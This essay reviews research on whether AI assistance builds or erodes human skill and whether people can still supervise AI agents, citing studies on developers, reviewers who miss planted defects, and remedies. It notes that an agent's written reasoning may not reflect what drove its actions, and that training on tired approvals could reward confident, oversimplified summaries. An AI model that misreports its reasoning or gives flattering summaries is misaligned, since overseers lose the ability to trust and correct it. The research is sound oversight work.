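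A study of 5,172 customer-support agents also suggests that people can keep what they gain from AI. Their firm introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. According to Tsipursky, access to it raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. Less experienced agents also seem to have picked up ways of communicating typical of stronger colleagues. The outages are weaker evidence than a planned test would be, and a support chat is simpler than most programming or legal work.

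In other studies, AI improved people's work only while they were using it, and they neither gained lasting skill nor lost any. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment in which AI helped people write emails and performance reviews but did not improve the work they later did alone. In another, AI let consultants without technical training do data science, but they could not do it afterward without the AI.

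### Do the results depend on who does the thinking?

Tsipursky suggests that differences in practice and feedback may explain why AI builds skill in some studies and prevents it in others. A support agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can use that in the next chat. Someone who pastes in a finished solution skips the practice and gets no feedback on their own ideas. This explanation matches Bainbridge's account of how operators learn. It also fits Yao's observation that players who trained with chess computers improved their ratings, since a chess computer replaces the opponent and the player still chooses their own moves.

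The best experimental support comes from a study in which Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students to practise with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower than the control group in a later exam without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, but its users' exam scores did not differ detectably from the control group's. The design of an AI tool can therefore affect what people learn.

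*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this and other experiments and finds effects in both directions. In one experiment, access to an AI assistant raised people's scores on a test without AI, and most of the gain lasted a week. In another set of experiments, with 1,222 participants, people did worse without AI after using it. In both cases, people who asked the AI for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished text or solutions. But people again chose how to use the AI, so those who were already better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations or hints.

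No experiment in Fan's review randomised who did the thinking. Three randomised the kind of help people got, but that doesn't determine how much they think, since a student can click through hints without thinking or study a complete solution closely. More effort is also not always better. In a trial with 329 students, those who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect, because beginners often did not know how to act on the prompts. Fan proposes experiments that randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation, record how people use it, and later test them without it.

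## Can people still supervise AI agents, and what would help?

An AI agent takes many steps before it reports back, so its supervisor has to judge those steps as well as the result. The record of one task can include the agent's plan, its written reasoning, the tools it chose and its messages to other agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents generate this material faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that the written reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent's actions.

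Many agents also stop to ask for permission, and the person who answers is usually the one who wants the task finished. After many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. An agent can delete files or expose private data, so a careless approval may cause damage that a later review can't undo.

### From writing code to supervising it

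Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. The first survey had 158 eligible participants and the second 101, and 95 people answered both. In the first survey, 80% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant. The share was nearly the same in the second, at 82%.

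On average, the engineers did not report spending much more time on reviewing, and they reported spending less on testing. Instead, they described directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. This work fits neither category, and Vella and Blincoe call it "supervisory engineering work". Engineers doing this work decide from one prompt to the next what to hand over to the AI, so Bainbridge's worry about boredom applies less here than her worry about loss of skill.

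In both surveys, 84% said AI had made them more productive. But among people who answered both, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback rose from 14% to 27%. These are self-reports from people who were still using AI, and most of them used Copilot or ChatGPT rather than agents.

### How developers supervise agents

Developers who use agents do much of their supervising before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them very experienced, in the summer of 2025. The developers restricted what the agent could do, drafted a plan with it and broke the task into small pieces, but they rarely watched it work.

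When the developers reviewed the result, several assumed the agent had done what its plan said, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts save time and may do little harm on a small task. But the agent may not have followed its plan, and tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Some developers avoided a full review because code they had not written took longer to understand, and because each time the agent fixed a problem they had to check everything again in case it had changed something else. One still read every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and nearly all used agents several times a week, so they probably understood agents better than most users do.

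Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers supervise agents on their own projects. They started from an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, but had to add a stage for waiting. While the agent worked, some developers planned another task, and one reported watching YouTube. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Some developers there described leaving agents to run for days, or having one model criticise another's plan until the two agreed. The researchers selected threads with the most material on supervision, so the sample doesn't measure how common these practices are.

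Developers who do not watch an agent work rely on finding any faults afterwards. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people do this. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks provided. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

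Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often the extra checks could not have revealed the fault. Some participants reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code. One billing function ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero and would not be. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

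Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results support Bainbridge's view that an overseer needs the skills of the job, and suggest that practice at delegating is a poor substitute.

Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly between the failure and the defect. This fits the automation conundrum, but the second group had only six people. The overall success rates are a poor guide to everyday work, because the researchers planted the defects and some were far harder to find than others.

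### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence is much better for some steps of that argument than for others.

Mitchell and colleagues say an overseer needs to know the job, sustain attention and understand what the agent is currently doing. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support the need for job knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues then argue that people who hand their work to AI practise these abilities less and so lose them. The evidence for this loss is thin. The Polish colonoscopy study is consistent with it, but the experiments on programmers mostly concern skills they never acquired. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Researchers recorded this during the writing, so it may only mean that these people were doing less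 of the work.

The next step in the argument is that overseers fall out of the loop when a system rarely needs their help. The support for this claim is largely an analogy with pilots and other operators, along with programmers' complaints that supervising agents is dull. The analogy fits someone who approves an agent's actions all day better than someone who lets it work alone and inspects the result.

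Both the interviews and the experiment provide direct evidence that people overseeing agents take shortcuts. Neither followed people long enough to show whether they take more shortcuts after months of use. Participants in the experiment got better between rounds, so overseeing an agent may even sharpen people's judgement if they find out what they missed. To test the central claim, researchers would need to measure how well people catch an agent's errors before and after a long period of use, as they would to test for any other deskilling.

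The argument ends with a feedback loop. Developers train AI models partly on human approval, so if tired overseers approve anything fluent, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful oversight even harder. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users prefer models that agree with them, but they describe the loop only as a potential one.

Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that users will adapt to agents in the way they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants with more experience of agents were no better at finding defects, which gives this argument some support.

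Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs are part of the answer. Others expect them to be enough, but users seldom study explanations closely, a wrong explanation can mislead them, and better tools do not relieve a reviewer's fatigue.

A third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers align AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on human ratings cannot replace good oversight because it depends on good ratings. This is a fair answer to anyone who relies on human ratings, but it does not address whether AI could do the checking.

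### What if AI checks the work?

If AI does both the work and the checking better than people can, people losing the skill may not matter much. This is the strongest objection to applying Bainbridge's argument to AI, because she was concerned about skills that somebody would still need.

Machine-checked proofs are the strongest example in support of the objection. An AI can write a proof that a program has a certain property, and a separate program can then verify every step. Nobody has to follow the proof, so Bainbridge's "impossible task" of checking a superior decision-maker disappears for this part of the work. But a person still has to judge whether the AI proved the right property. If an agent proves that the billing function never returns a negative balance, the faulty version, which ignores refunds, still passes because it only ever adds charges. Someone has to understand billing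 to choose a property that would expose the fault.

Most knowledge work does not allow such proofs. When one AI model reviews a contract that another drafted, it gives a second opinion, which is worth less if both models tend to make the same mistakes. A model that reviews its own draft is even less independent.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model what happens to human skill when an automated checker improves. In the model, an organisation pays to keep its reviewers in practice, but it spends less when the checker is good because skilled reviewers then catch fewer additional errors. In a numerical example, the best checker and the reviewers together catch 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% with the weakest checker. But the organisation with the best checker has stopped routine practice altogether, so when the checker first becomes unavailable,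 its reviewers catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for reviewers who worked with the weakest checker.

These numbers are illustrative, and they partly support the objection. Even if the reviewers never recovered their skill, the organisation with the best checker would catch more errors overall unless the checker was unavailable about a fifth of the time or more. In the model, the reviewers do recover, and the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods. The better checker also lowers the total expected cost of errors and training.

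The objection is therefore strong where the checker's failures are rare, obvious and do little harm, but weak where a single missed error could be disastrous or where the checker can fail unnoticed, a possibility the model leaves out. An organisation can also insure against outages by maintaining people's skills. In the example, keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors during any outage adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones.

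### Which remedies address which problem?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many remedies that address different problems. A reviewer may approve an error because they lack the skill to find it or because they are tired, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

| Problem | Proposed remedy | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| People do not know what the AI is doing or where it fails | Transparency (Endsley); continuous feedback (Simkute and colleagues) | More to read |
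| The AI interrupts at bad moments | Interruptions timed for natural breaks (Simkute and colleagues) | Some problems surface later |
| It is unclear who does what | A clear division of tasks (Simkute and colleagues) | More planning |
| People accept answers too readily | Deliberate friction (Mitchell and colleagues) | Slower work, less satisfied users |
| Attention fades | Breaks and rotation (Mitchell and colleagues) | More staff time |
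| Skill fades | Regular practice without AI (Endsley; Mitchell and colleagues) | Lost output |
| Nobody knows how well the person and the AI catch errors together | Joint testing (Endsley) | New tests after each update |

Endsley uses "transparency" to mean that a system shows what information it is using, what it is trying to do, what it will do next and how well it is coping. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites two meta-analyses from 2022 which found that transparency improved situation awareness and helped keep people in the loop, though both predate today's agents. There is also some evidence from language models. Kim and colleagues (cited by Dhanorkar and colleagues) found that people over-relied on AI less often when its answers expressed uncertainty. But agents already display a great deal of their reasoning, and most of the developers in the interviews did not read it. Dissanayake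 and colleagues suggest telling users which requirements the passing checks don't cover. That would be shorter and give users more reason to read it, but they have not tested the idea.

Simkute and colleagues also cite general research in which people returned to an interrupted task faster if they had been warned first. On dividing tasks between people and AI, they cite a test of generative AI in which both expert and inexperienced copywriters produced worse work when the AI wrote most of the text than when it only gave feedback on their writing. Using AI only for feedback means that people have to do more of the writing.

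Deliberate friction makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by having them record their own decision first. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that it can reduce over-reliance on AI advice, but Mitchell and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that users may like these systems less. Companies that sell AI tools therefore have a reason to leave it out. The closest test on generative AI is Bastani and colleagues' school experiment, in which hints did less harm than full answers, but it tested learning, not the supervision of agents.

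Aviation and nuclear power have long required practice. Gan and Gan report that American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and that airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they landed by hand than total experience was. That finding is a correlation, and flying by hand is partly a physical skill, so it may not apply to knowledge work. A similar rule for programmers might also be unpopular, since many of the developers METR studied held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

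Hours of practice do not prove that a skill has survived. Endsley therefore recommends testing the person and the AI together, including on the AI's failures, and repeating the tests when the system changes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, and participants did better after they saw their results. This is weak evidence that such feedback helps, because every participant received it, so they may have improved through practice alone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

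Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to the thinking behind many such remedies. They argue that human factors, the study of how people work with machines, treats variation in human work as a fault to control through training, procedures, design and automation. In their view, systems work because people vary what they do to compensate for things designers failed to foresee. They describe anaesthetic teams who had to rearrange the display of a new patient monitor before each operation, because its standard layout did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

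Their paper is about human factors in general, but the complaint applies to some of the remedies for AI. A compulsory question before every approval applies the same check to trivial and dangerous changes. A developer who skims a prototype but reads production code line by line is using good judgement, and a rule that fixed the review time for both would interfere with that. But people also adapt in ways that make oversight worse, such as trusting passing tests. Planted errors have an advantage over rules about how to review because they let people choose their own methods and show them which ones fail.
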